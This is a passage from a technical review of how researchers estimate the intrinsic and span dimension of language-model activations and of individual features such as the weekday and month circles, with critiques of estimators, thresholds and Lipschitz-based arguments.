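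The estimates were on the order of ten at every layer. They rose to a peak and then fell. They stayed high from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 in four of the models, and from about layer 17 to layer 23 in OPT. A second, usually smaller peak followed near the last layer.

Shuffling the words of each corpus before cutting it into sequences kept the word frequencies but destroyed grammar and meaning, and the estimates stayed low throughout. In Pythia's public intermediate versions, the peak grew during training. The profile therefore depends on something the model has learned about language. One weakness of the shuffling test is that Cheng and colleagues chose the neighbour rank separately for each data set by looking for a plateau. The closer of the two ranks ranged from 16 to 128 on normal text and from 8 to 256 on shuffled text, so some comparisons between normal and shuffled text also differ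 in neighbourhood scale.

Smaller models have similar profiles. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) pooled about 1,800 activations per layer, one from each token position in a set of Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Coordinates | Peak (TwoNN) | Peak (MLE) | Final layer (MLE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
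| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

Mabrok concludes that activations lie on a smooth manifold that uses only 1% to 3% of the available dimensions. The sample is too small to support that. Eckmann and Ruelle's limit on the dimension that can be estimated from 1,800 points is about 6.5, and Mabrok's estimates are three to five times as high. Tokens from the same passage are also not independent draws. The estimates for the six models may agree closely partly because they all used about the same number of points.

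### The peak as a phase of abstraction

Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the phase in which a model first builds an abstract description of its input. Some of their evidence comes from probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the input from one layer's activations. Probes for surface properties, such as sentence length, became less accurate as the estimated dimension rose, while probes for grammar and meaning came close to their best accuracy within the peak. The grammar and meaning tasks included detecting whether two neighbouring words were in the wrong order and whether a random word had replaced a noun or verb. The accuracy of classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also levelled off within the peak.

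Texts that were nearest neighbours in one model's peak layers were usually close together in another model's peak layers, although this also happened in some layers outside the peaks. Models whose peak began earlier tended to predict the next word better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the average prediction error. The correlation between the height of the peak and the error was −0.46, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Both correlations use 15 combinations of model and corpus but only five models, so one unusual model, such as OPT with its late peak, can have a large influence.

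Further support comes from *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026), which used each layer's activations to predict brain scans of people listening to stories. In five of six language models, a layer's estimated dimension had a rank correlation of at least 0.82 with how well that layer predicted the scans. In the sixth, Pythia-160M, the correlation was 0.33. The layers that predicted the scans best lay 40% to 70% of the way through the models, while next-word prediction kept improving up to the last layer. Fine-tuning models to predict brain activity raised both their estimated dimension and how much meaning probes could read from them.

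Joshi and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in dimension, but they interpret the peak as a sign that the model is reaching a decision. They gave 28 models multiple-choice questions and converted the activations at each layer into a provisional answer. In most models, the peak coincided with the layer at which a confident answer first appeared. The peak was clear in what each layer's feed-forward block, which processes tokens separately, adds to the activation. The dimension of the activation itself changed more gradually.

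The two interpretations are compatible, since a model may need an abstract description of a question before it can answer. But other things also change in the middle layers, and a correlation across 32 layers can't show which change produces the peak. The brain experiment changed the training goal and measured the resulting dimension, so it doesn't show whether a higher dimension helps the model. Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that constrain a layer's dimension and measure the effect on language processing.

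### Local and global neighbourhoods

The estimate also depends on how often each word occurs at the end of a text. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (August 2026) isolates this effect with samples of 10,000 activations from texts that end in nouns, varying the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. Activations of the same noun in different contexts tend to cluster, so a point's nearest neighbours are activations of the same noun until the sample has no more of them.

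Let $N$ be the sample size and $n$ the number of nouns, so each noun has $m = N/n$ activations. GRIDE compares the distances to the $(k/2)$-th and $k$-th nearest neighbours. If $k < m$, both neighbours can belong to the same noun, which is the local regime. If $k/2 \ge m$, both must belong to other nouns, which is the global regime. In between, the estimate mixes the two regimes.

The transition should therefore begin at $n = N/k$. For 10,000 activations and $k = 128$, that is about 78 nouns. The prediction has no fitted parameters, and it held at six neighbourhood scales in eight models.

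Samples with fewer different nouns give higher estimates in the local regime and lower estimates in the global regime. A difference in the number of words can therefore reverse a comparison between word classes. With 25 words in each class and 400 activations per word, prepositions had a higher dimension than nouns. In ordinary text, nouns appeared to have the higher dimension at nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words, with fewer than four activations each on average, while the preposition sample contained about 43 words with more than 200 each. At $k = 128$, the noun estimate was therefore mostly global and the preposition estimate mostly local.

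The peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, which suggests it is not a by-product of word counts. Samples at the transition had a second, sharper peak near the end, which is an artefact of the clusters loosening in late layers. Points there keep as few as 20% to 40% of the same-noun neighbours they could have, so the estimate moves from the local towards the global regime. The same effect might contribute to the late peaks that Cheng and colleagues observed.

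Profiles from ordinary text average over both regimes. The word "the" makes up roughly 5% of English text, so it ends about 500 of 10,000 random sequences. The 64 nearest neighbours of an activation on "the" can therefore all be other cases of "the", while an activation on a rare word has no neighbours from the same word. Word frequency can't explain why shuffling flattens the profile, because shuffled text has the same word frequencies.

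### Estimates for individual texts

A layer profile gives one number for thousands of texts. In November 2026, Domenichelli and colleagues instead estimated a separate dimension for each of 2,000 short English excerpts, using the 1,000 nearest neighbours of its last-token activation among those of 15,000 reference texts. They tried to predict these estimates from 46 properties of the excerpts, such as length, the share of nouns and pronouns, sentence structure and word frequency. The table shows the $R^2$ of the predictions on excerpts held out from fitting, which is the share of the variation in the estimates that the predictions explain.

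| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

In early layers, excerpt length was the best predictor of the dimension estimate, and longer excerpts had higher estimates. In middle layers, excerpts with many common nouns and long words had lower estimates, and in some models those with many pronouns and explicit subjects had higher ones. Technical writing therefore tends to have a lower estimated dimension than narrative. Word frequencies barely improved the predictions. Predictions from the model's surprisal on the text had an $R^2$ near or below zero.

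The result depends on the estimator and the neighbourhood scale. In the middle layer of Qwen, $R^2$ was 0.55 with ESS, the angle-based estimator used in the main analysis, but only 0.24 with MLE. $R^2$ also rose from 0.17 with 10 neighbours to 0.61 with 3,000, a fifth of all reference texts. Part of this increase comes from less noisy estimates. But large neighbourhoods also overlap, so texts of the same kind share most of their neighbours and get similar estimates, which a predictor can match just by recognising the kind of text. These results are good evidence that different kinds of text occupy regions of different shape, but weaker evidence about the geometry close to any one text.

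### A cloud of texts and a cloud of tokens

Some studies use "the dimension of a text" for a different quantity. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2025) treats each text as a separate cloud of points, one per token, and estimates the cloud's dimension from persistent homology. The average estimate was about 8 for scientific writing, 8 to 9 for encyclopedic and news texts, and up to 10.5 for fiction. Repetition lowered the estimate and a varied vocabulary raised it. This is plausible because a paper that repeats the same terms produces tight clusters of similar activations.

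Technical prose also had the lower dimension in the study of individual excerpts, but the two measurements can disagree, because the cloud of tokens describes the variety within one text, while the cloud of texts describes how texts differ at one position. For example, if thousands of texts all read "The meeting is on" followed by a day of the week, the tokens within each text are different words with quite different activations, but the last-token activations have only seven possible values across all the texts.

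| One point in the cloud | Example | Variation that the estimate reflects |
|---|---|---|
| The last token of one text | Cheng and colleagues | Differences between texts |
| One token of a single text | Pedashenko and colleagues | Differences between words and contexts within the text |
| Any token of any text | Mabrok | Both |

Clouds of tokens are also small. Pedashenko and colleagues accepted texts as short as 150 tokens, which provide only 150 points. Eckmann and Ruelle's limit for that many points is about 4.4. The differences between genres are more reliable than the dimension estimates themselves.

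### The argument that true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer argue that rising profiles can't reflect the true dimension at all. Their argument concerns Lipschitz maps, which are functions that stretch distances by at most a fixed factor $L$:

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\| .$$

Such a map sends every point within distance $r$ of $x$ to a point within distance $Lr$ of $f(x)$. The ball of radius $Lr$ around $f(x)$ therefore holds at least as much probability as the original ball around $x$. If the original ball holds about $\rho r^d$, a ball of radius $s$ around $f(x)$ holds at least

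$$\rho \left(\frac{s}{L}\right)^d = \frac{\rho}{L^d}\, s^d .$$

As $s$ shrinks, this probability falls no faster than $s^d$, so the pointwise dimension at $f(x)$ is at most $d$. It can be lower, because a Lipschitz map can flatten a surface into a curve.

If each layer of a neural network is a Lipschitz map of the one before, the dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. The usual components of a network are Lipschitz, including matrix multiplication, ReLU, normalisation and the addition of a layer's output to its input. Standard attention, the operation through which a token receives information from earlier tokens, is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded, so the result holds for models with standard attention only under that assumption.

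Estimates do rise across layers, both in the image classifiers and language models that Schulte and Rügamer tested and in earlier work. Researchers often defend such estimates as lower bounds that are still useful for comparing layers. That defence requires the bias to be similar at every layer, but the true dimension can't rise, so a rising estimate means the bias changes between layers. Sorting the data into groups doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem applies to each group separately. When Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension for one category of images at a time, the estimates still rose.

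A second argument applies only to language models. Because the vocabulary is finite, the possible prompts are countable, and each prompt that occurs has positive probability. The pointwise dimension of their activations is therefore zero at every layer, for the same reason as in a finite data set.

### Whether the theorem covers last-token activations

The theorem needs each layer's points to be a function of the previous layer's points. This is true if a point contains everything the layer computes, as in the image classifiers. It isn't true of last-token activations. If $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the activation at position $t$ and layer $\ell$, the next layer computes

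$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = F\bigl(h_1^{(\ell)}, h_2^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell)}\bigr),$$

which depends on every earlier position. Two texts can have the same last-token activation at one layer and different ones at the next. Schulte and Rügamer mention this dependence when they explain why the last token is a good choice for measurement, but they still treat the rise in its dimension as a contradiction of the theorem.

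In one sample from the noun experiments, all 10,000 activations come from texts that end in the same noun. Before the first layer, the last token is the same vector in every text, so the cloud is a single point with dimension zero. The activations then spread out as attention brings in information from the earlier words. If the theorem covered last-token activations, the cloud would have to remain a single point through all layers, and the model could never use the context.

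The theorem does cover the activations of all positions taken together. Selecting the last position from this longer list is also a Lipschitz map, so

$$d(\text{last token, layer } \ell) \;\le\; d(\text{all tokens, layer } \ell) \;\le\; d(\text{all tokens, input}) .$$

This sets an upper bound on the last token's dimension but lets the dimension rise towards it. If each of 20 input vectors could vary continuously along one coordinate, independently of the others, the last token would start with dimension 1, and attention could raise that to 20 by copying each coordinate into a separate direction. The Lipschitz argument is therefore sound for image classifiers but doesn't rule out the rising profiles of language models.

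The finite-vocabulary argument has no such gap, since it covers any function of the prompt. It also makes the Lipschitz argument unnecessary for language models, because a dimension that is zero everywhere can't rise. But the finite-vocabulary argument concerns distances smaller than those between possible activations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens, and a sample of 10,000 contains no information about distances that small.

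### What remains if dimension depends on scale

An estimate can still describe the data at the scale of the neighbourhoods the estimator uses, and at a fixed scale a Lipschitz map can raise the estimate. For example, points may be spread over a strip of length 1 and width 0.001. If neighbours are about 0.1 apart, the strip looks like a line. A layer that stretches the width by a factor of 1,000 turns the strip into a square, and the estimate rises from 1 to 2. The true dimension is 2 before and after, consistent with the theorem.

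If dimension estimates are interpreted as scale-dependent, their profiles can rise, even in image classifiers. Comparisons between trained and untrained models, or between normal and shuffled text, still hold as long as the neighbourhood scale and word counts match. But an estimate of 15 isn't evidence that a model uses 15 coordinates or that there is a smooth manifold.

The evidence for a plateau is also weak. Cheng and colleagues found that halving or doubling the neighbour ranks hardly changed their estimates. But in 15 dimensions, the 128th neighbour is only about 15% further away than the 16th, so the check covers a narrow range of distances.

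### Neighbour distances and the spread of variance

Schulte and Rügamer also looked for the cause of the rise, using 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The number of coordinates can't be the cause because it is the same at every layer. The average cosine between activations also hardly changed with depth, but the distances between neighbours grew from layer to layer, along with the length of the activations.

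The estimates rose in early layers because the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. Multiplying every distance by the same factor would have left the ratios, and therefore the estimates, unchanged. Suppose a point's 32nd neighbour is at distance 1 and its 64th at 1.1, which corresponds to a dimension of about 7. If both distances grow by 1, the ratio falls from 1.1 to 1.05 and the estimate rises to about 14. Noise has the same effect on the estimate, but here the added distance may reflect useful information. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the model moves the last-token activations apart as it adds the specific context of each prompt. In later layers, distant neighbours moved away slightly faster than near ones, and the estimates fell.

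They found that the profiles closely resemble those of the variance spectrum's entropy, which is the logarithm of the effective rank. This entropy rose in early layers and fell in later ones in language models, and it also followed the dimension estimates in image models. A Lipschitz map can raise this entropy freely. In the strip example, the effective rank rises from almost exactly 1 to 2, as the dimension estimate does. They therefore propose reading layer profiles as a measure of how evenly variance is spread over linear directions.

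The resemblance is strong evidence that the two measures respond to the same change in the activations, but they aren't interchangeable. The entropy uses the whole cloud, whereas GRIDE uses only neighbours. A long helix, for example, has dimension 1 at short range, but its variance is spread over three directions. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello also tried linear measures of dimension, which were less closely related to brain activity than the GRIDE estimates. Pedashenko and colleagues put the linear dimension of their token clouds at about 60, compared with a local estimate of about 10. The figure of 60 is indirect, because it is the number of principal components whose combined share of the variance correlates most strongly with the local estimate.

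### Why a layer's dimension says little about one feature

Under the additive model, an activation is the sum of contributions from all active features, and different texts activate different features. A layer's point cloud therefore mixes sums over different sets of features, and both the summing and the mixing obscure the dimension of the individual features.

The sum hides a feature because the other active features largely determine which activations are neighbours. Suppose the weekday feature is a circle of radius 1, and the other features put two typical activations 20 apart. Moving one activation to the opposite side of the circle changes the squared distance by at most 4, from 400 to 404, so the distance itself changes by at most about 0.5%. Texts about the same weekday are then hardly more likely to be neighbours than texts about different weekdays.

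Most features are too rare to change the estimate for the whole mixture much. If a feature is active in one text in a thousand, a sample of 10,000 activations contains about ten where it is active. Even if those ten had the distance ratios of a curve and the rest had those of a 15-dimensional shape, TwoNN's estimate would fall only from 15 to about 14.8.

An estimate of 15 could come from fifteen independent one-dimensional features, all active in every text. It could also come from hundreds of active features, since estimators greatly underestimate high dimensions and weak features barely affect the distances between points. The estimate may rise towards the middle layers because more features are active there or because their strengths are more equal, even if no single feature gains a dimension. A peak of 15 therefore doesn't justify giving a dictionary blocks of 15 directions.

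## Isolating a single feature and estimating its dimension

To measure one feature, an analyst must first separate it from the other features active at the same time. When the target is the weekday feature, the others are noise. They lie along particular directions, can be much larger than the weekday feature, and some correlate with it, so they don't behave like independent Gaussian noise. For example, "Sunday" probably appears more often than "Tuesday" in texts about church, so religion features would be active more often in a sample of Sundays. Collecting more text doesn't remove this difference.

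Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used fully synthetic data to measure how other features affect the estimated dimension of a target feature. They built activations from a target feature with a single direction and a random selection of other features, then applied TwoNN to the differences between examples from two classes. The estimate tended to rise with the number of other active features (rank correlation 0.37), although the target feature always had one dimension.

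### Averaging over controlled prompts

The simplest way to isolate a feature is to write prompts that differ only in the concept's value. An analyst might take templates such as "The meeting is on", complete each one with all seven weekdays, and record the activation at the weekday token. If day $d$ contributes $m_d$, template $t$ contributes $c_t$ and $\varepsilon_{d,t}$ is noise, the activation is

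$$x_{d,t} = m_d + c_t + \varepsilon_{d,t} .$$

Averaging over templates gives $m_d + \bar c$ plus a small error. The term $\bar c$ is the same for every day, so subtracting the mean of the seven averages removes it.

This cancellation requires every template to appear with every day. Suppose the weekday circle has radius 1 and the other features put two typical activations 20 apart, as in the earlier example. If we instead averaged 400 unrelated texts for each day, the averages for two days would differ by about $20/\sqrt{400} = 1$ because of those other features alone. Reducing this difference to 0.1 would take 40,000 texts for each day.

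Even with shared templates, the averages reflect every difference between the seven words, such as spelling, frequency and whether the word names a weekend day. Each of these can add a direction unrelated to position in the week.

Averaging also removes real variation. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved Mistral 7B's activation along the weekday circle towards Sunday, while "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. An average over contexts reduces all of these positions to one point per day and hides any variation in the feature's strength.

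Finally, seven centred averages can span at most six dimensions, and they would normally span all six even if they contained only noise. A count of six is therefore no evidence that the feature is six-dimensional.

### Supervised subspaces

A supervised method uses labelled activations to find the directions that best predict the label. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) compared five such methods on the older text model BERT and the speech model HuBERT. For the subspace spanned by each method's directions, they tested how well a classifier could predict the concept from the coordinates inside it and from those outside it.

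One study looked for the subspace where BERT represents a person's gender, using either the weights of an ordinary classifier or LEACE, a method designed to erase a concept. Each method found a one-dimensional subspace that preserved all the information about gender that a linear classifier could read from the full activation. But a new classifier could still predict gender from the coordinates outside the first classifier's subspace, and could barely do so from those outside LEACE's. BERT therefore stores gender redundantly, and several different subspaces can each appear to be the only gender subspace.

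These methods usually take the dimension from the number of labels, so two genders give one direction and 40 speakers give about 40. Naowarat and colleagues also enlarged the subspace for speaker identity in HuBERT from 40 to 700 directions, using recordings of 1,172 speakers. As the subspace grew, it captured steadily more information about the speaker but also more about the speech sounds they were making, and no particular size marked the end of the speaker feature.

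### Supervised multidimensional scaling

Supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS) tests whether activations fit a proposed shape. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* to study how language models represent dates, times and durations. The analyst gives each activation $x_i$ a label $y_i$, such as the day of the year, and chooses a shape, which determines the distance $d(y_i, y_j)$ between any two labels. For example, 31 December is close to 1 January on a circle but at the opposite end of a line.

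SMDS then looks for a linear map $W$ into a few dimensions that reproduces these distances. The measure of fit is the stress on activations held out from fitting:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \bigl(\|W x_i - W x_j\| - d(y_i, y_j)\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d(y_i, y_j)^2} .$$

Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes by their stress, which is lower for better fits. A circle fitted dates best in nearly all their models, and a line with logarithmic spacing fitted durations best. When they shuffled the labels on the duration task as a control, the score $-\log S$, which is higher for better fits, fell from 2.2–2.6 to about 0.5 in three models.

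The best shape also depended on the question in the prompt. The prompts described what three people did on different dates. At the last token, the best shape was a circle when the question was who acted first, and separate clusters when it was who acted in a particular season. After centring, a circle spans two dimensions and four equally distant clusters span three, so the same dates can give different span dimensions for different questions.

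The analyst chooses how many dimensions $W$ maps into, so SMDS doesn't estimate the feature's dimension. Tiblias and colleagues used three, which was enough for all the shapes they tested. A good fit to a circle doesn't prove that the feature is only a circle. For example, the nine-direction curve that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to numbers would also fit a circle well, because a linear map can keep the two directions for the period of 10 and discard the rest.

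When a feature takes only a few values, a linear map can fit them to almost any shape. If the seven weekday averages are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any seven points the analyst chooses, including points on a circle with the days in alphabetical order. Testing on new sentences doesn't solve this, because they contain the same seven days. The problem is less serious for the date task, which has 365 values.

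### Clustering the directions of a sparse autoencoder

Supervised methods find only features that someone has thought to label. Engels and colleagues searched without labels, using SAEs that other researchers had trained on GPT-2 small and their own SAEs for Mistral 7B. They expected an SAE to represent a circular feature with many units whose directions point around the circle, because this requires fewer active units at a time than representing it with two. Neighbouring units would then have similar directions, so a group of similar units might correspond to one feature. Their procedure has four steps:

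1. Group the SAE's units by the cosine similarity of their directions.
2. For each group, keep the activations that switch on at least one of its units.
3. Reconstruct these activations from that group alone, setting all other units to zero.
4. Apply PCA to the reconstructions and test whether the result is a genuine multi-dimensional feature.

The third step isolates the feature by grouping similar SAE units. For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues used spectral clustering to sort about 25,000 units from layer 7 into 1,000 groups. The Mistral SAE had 65,536 units, too many for that method, so they linked each unit to its two most similar ones and removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5. This left about 2,700 connected groups. A cutoff that is too low merges nearly all units into one group, and one that is too high breaks up the weekday group.

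In GPT-2, groups of 9, 16 and 10 SAE directions formed circles for the weekdays, the months and the years of the 20th century, respectively. The weekday and month circles appeared in the second and third principal components, and the year circle in the third and fourth. The first component mostly reflected the feature's strength. In Mistral, circles were found only for weekdays and months. The word "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lay between December and January.

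PCA uses no labels, so the order of the points is real evidence. The seven days of the week can appear around a circle in 360 orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, and only one is the calendar order. Twelve months have almost 20 million possible orders.

The reconstruction from a group of n SAE units spans at most n dimensions, however complicated the feature is. It also omits any part of the feature that the SAE assigned to units outside the group or failed to reconstruct. If another feature uses some of the same units, its contribution remains in the reconstruction.

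Engels and colleagues tested the procedure on synthetic data with two circles in perpendicular planes and recovered both almost exactly. But each synthetic activation contained a point from only one circle, so the test didn't cover features that are active together, which is the main difficulty in real activations.

### Testing whether a feature is irreducible

Under the definition that Engels and colleagues use, a multi-dimensional feature must be irreducible, meaning that it can't be split into simpler ones. They test this with two scores. For a two-dimensional feature $f$, they rotate the axes, call the new coordinates $a$ and $b$, and compute

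$$S(f) = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a; b), \qquad M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \varepsilon \sqrt{E\bigl[(v \cdot f + c)^2\bigr]}\right).$$

The separability index $S$ uses the mutual information $I$, which measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other. If some rotation makes the coordinates independent, $S$ is zero and the feature splits into two. The mixture index $M_\varepsilon$ is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a straight line. A high value suggests that the cloud combines features that don't occur together, since many points have almost no variation in one direction. An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\varepsilon$.

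| Cloud of points | Separability index | Mixture index ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, irreducible | 2.68 bits | 0.18 |
| Weekdays in GPT-2 | 0.95 bits | 0.48 |
| Synthetic, reducible | 0.37 bits | 0.64 |

The weekday circle lies between the two synthetic examples. Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 groups by the product of $S$ and $1 - M_\varepsilon$, averaged over several pairs of principal components. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. With a different way of combining the two scores, weekdays and years moved to 8th and 12th, but months fell to 105th. The scores therefore help in choosing which groups to inspect, but they don't clearly separate real multi-dimensional features from the rest.

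These tests also don't estimate a feature's dimension. Engels and colleagues applied them to only two components at a time, so a feature that needs three or more directions could score poorly in every pair. They suggest this may be one reason they found so few interpretable examples. Small groups are also a problem, because they estimated mutual information by counting points in a grid, which gives values that are too high when there are few points.

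### Causal tests of the calendar circles

A circle in a plot might have no effect on what the model does. To test whether it does, Engels and colleagues used prompts that require adding days or months, such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems correctly, and Mistral 7B got 31 weekday and 125 month problems right. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 and 10, so a clear circle doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it.

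"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" takes Llama and Mistral activations at the weekday or month token, reduces them to five principal components to limit overfitting, and fits a plane in which the days or months lie on a circle. It then moves the activation to another day or month's position on the circle and sets everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as strongly as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about that day or month. When points at other angles and distances from the centre were tested in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

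They also repeated the Mistral experiment with the plane from the SAE group. They measured the effect as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a more negative result means a stronger effect. At layer 8, the SAE plane gave −2.01 and the fitted plane −2.58. With the same planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, but the fitted plane had almost no effect. The SAE plane may therefore be closer to the directions the model uses across layers.

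These experiments are strong evidence that two directions are enough to change the answer to a weekday problem. They don't show that the weekday feature has only two directions, since another task might depend on a different direction, such as one that separates workdays from weekends.

### Mixtures of factor analyzers

A mixture of factor analyzers divides activation space into regions and fits a small subspace to the variation in each one. An activation in region $k$ has the form

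$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the $R$ columns of $W_k$ are its main directions of variation, and $z$ contains the coordinates along them. The noise $\varepsilon$ is independent in each coordinate.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted such mixtures to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used 100 million activations for each mixture, which had roughly 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. They started from the centres of K-means clusters, then adjusted all parameters to make the observed activations as likely as possible. Some regions covered a broad theme such as films, while others covered a single word in different contexts.

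Every region had $R = 10$ directions. Shafran and colleagues describe this as a conservative approximation to the local intrinsic dimension, chosen partly to limit the compute needed for training. The value 10 is therefore an assumption of the model rather than an estimate from the data. An analyst could count how many of a region's directions have substantial variance, but the count could not exceed ten.

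The number of regions also affects the count. A region that covers a whole circle needs two directions, but if twenty regions each cover a short arc, one direction is nearly enough for each. The count therefore moves from span dimension towards intrinsic dimension as the regions get smaller. Shafran and colleagues found that larger mixtures had more narrow regions, especially in Gemma, and that several neighbouring regions often covered one broader concept together.

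The method also doesn't separate features that are active at the same time. Each region contains complete activations, so its ten directions describe everything that varies there. In one Llama region centred on the word "National", for example, the directions reflect the contexts in which the word appears. The method works best for finding regions where variation is simple enough to study further.

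### The line-length curve

The character-count curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a better test case than the weekdays because it has many more values. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, and its span dimension is 6 at the 95% threshold.

The six directions come from the measured variances, but the intrinsic dimension of 1 follows from the choice to average the activations at each value of a single variable, the count. If the representation also varied with a second quantity, averaging would have removed that variation. Detecting it would require examining how individual activations scatter around the averages.

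There is good evidence that the model uses this curve. Gurnee and colleagues traced how it adds up the lengths of tokens to get the current count. Attention then twists the curve so that the model can estimate how much room is left on the line. The model represents its estimates along perpendicular directions, so a linear boundary separates the cases where it should break the line from those where it should not. Interventions on the activations supported this account. Gurnee and colleagues also found character sequences that disrupt the count, and they compare these sequences to visual illusions.

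T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports a similar analysis of open models and finds SAE units that respond most strongly around a particular position in the line. The automatically generated descriptions of these units often omitted their role in counting, so searching such descriptions to collect a feature's units may miss part of the feature.

### Why a feature might form a manifold

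*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes a theory of how distances between activations could correspond to relations between concept values. Under this theory, the cosine similarity between representations may encode a feature's geometry through the shortest paths along its manifold. The paper tests the theory's main assumptions and predictions on text embeddings and language model activations.

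A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let $u(z)$ be a vector of length 1 that represents the value $z$. Suppose that for two similar values a small distance $\delta$ apart, such as two nearby times of day, the cosine similarity is about $1 - c\,\delta^2$ for some constant $c$. Then

$$\|u(z) - u(z')\|^2 = 2 - 2\,u(z)\cdot u(z') \approx 2c\,\delta^2 .$$

A small step of length $\delta$ in the concept therefore becomes a step of length $\sqrt{2c}\,\delta$ in activation space. Lengths along the manifold are sums of these small steps, so they are proportional to lengths in the concept, and the manifold and the concept have the same intrinsic dimension.

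The span dimension depends on how quickly similarity falls off at larger distances. If the concept is a circle and the cosine similarity at angle $\theta$ is

$$a_0 + a_1 \cos\theta + a_2 \cos 2\theta + \dots ,$$

each positive coefficient after $a_0$ adds two directions. A similarity of exactly $\cos\theta$ gives a flat circle with two. If only close neighbours are similar, more terms are needed and the curve bends through more directions, although its intrinsic dimension is still 1.

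### How the threshold changes the answer

The same reasoning shows how much a variance threshold can affect the result for weekdays. Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.6 between adjacent days, 0.2 between days two apart, and 0 between days three apart. This arrangement is perfectly regular and noise-free. After centring, its six directions form three pairs, which hold 75.4%, 16.9% and 7.6% of the variance.

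| Measure | Dimension of the weekday feature |
|---|---|
| Directions for 75% of variance | 2 |
| Directions for 90% of variance | 4 |
| Directions for 95% of variance | 5 |
| Directions for 98% of variance | 6 |
| Stable rank | 2.7 |
| Participation ratio | 3.3 |

The span dimension of these points can correctly be described as 2 or 6, depending on the level of accuracy required. A plot of the first two components would show a neat circle, from which an analyst could easily conclude that the dimension is 2, while the 98% rule would give 6.

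Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied a 98% rule to Llama-3-8B in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. They gave the model prompts with twelve examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new case. Using layer 30 activations for 34 relations, they computed the covariance between each coordinate and the target labels, then kept the fewest directions that held 98% of the total squared covariance. This gave 68 to 73 dimensions, depending on the run.

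They then corrupted the examples, for instance by shuffling the answers, which lowered the model's accuracy from 66.0% to 40.0%. Copying 73 directions from the activation for the intact prompt raised accuracy to 60.5%, recovering 78.8% of the loss. Copying the other 4,023 directions had no effect.

The subspace clearly matters for the task, but its 73 dimensions cover 34 relations together, so 73 isn't the dimension of a single feature. Labels that identified only the relation could have produced at most 34 directions, so the labels must also have differed between answers within a relation. A lower threshold would have given a smaller subspace, and finding how many directions the task needs would require comparing subspaces of several sizes.

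A model's behaviour doesn't always identify the right subspace size either. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods of locating concepts such as animals, countries and weekdays, using subspaces of 1 to 16 directions. They sampled points from each subspace, moved the model's activations towards them, and scored whether the resulting text was fluent, relevant and varied. For subspaces centred on the concept's average activation, the score hardly changed with the number of directions. In Gemma-3-1B, the best of these methods scored 1.59 out of 2, but sampling around the average without any special directions still scored 1.39, though this worked much less well in the other models. Much of the success in Gemma-3-1B therefore came from starting at the average, so good steering is little evidence of a concept's dimension.

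### Why a stable estimate can be wrong

Repeating an estimate on new samples or with different settings reveals only errors that change from one run to the next, so a consistent result, which researchers often take as a sign of accuracy, can still be wrong. Tang and colleagues found that the number of directions stayed in a narrow range when they changed the sample size or the number of examples in the prompt. This shows that the 98% rule gives reproducible results, but not that 98% is the right threshold, because every run used the same rule.

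Averaging over prompts has the same limitation. More templates make the seven weekday averages more precise, but they don't recover the variation between early and late Monday. If an SAE leaves part of a feature out of a group of units, every sample reconstructed from that group lacks that part too.

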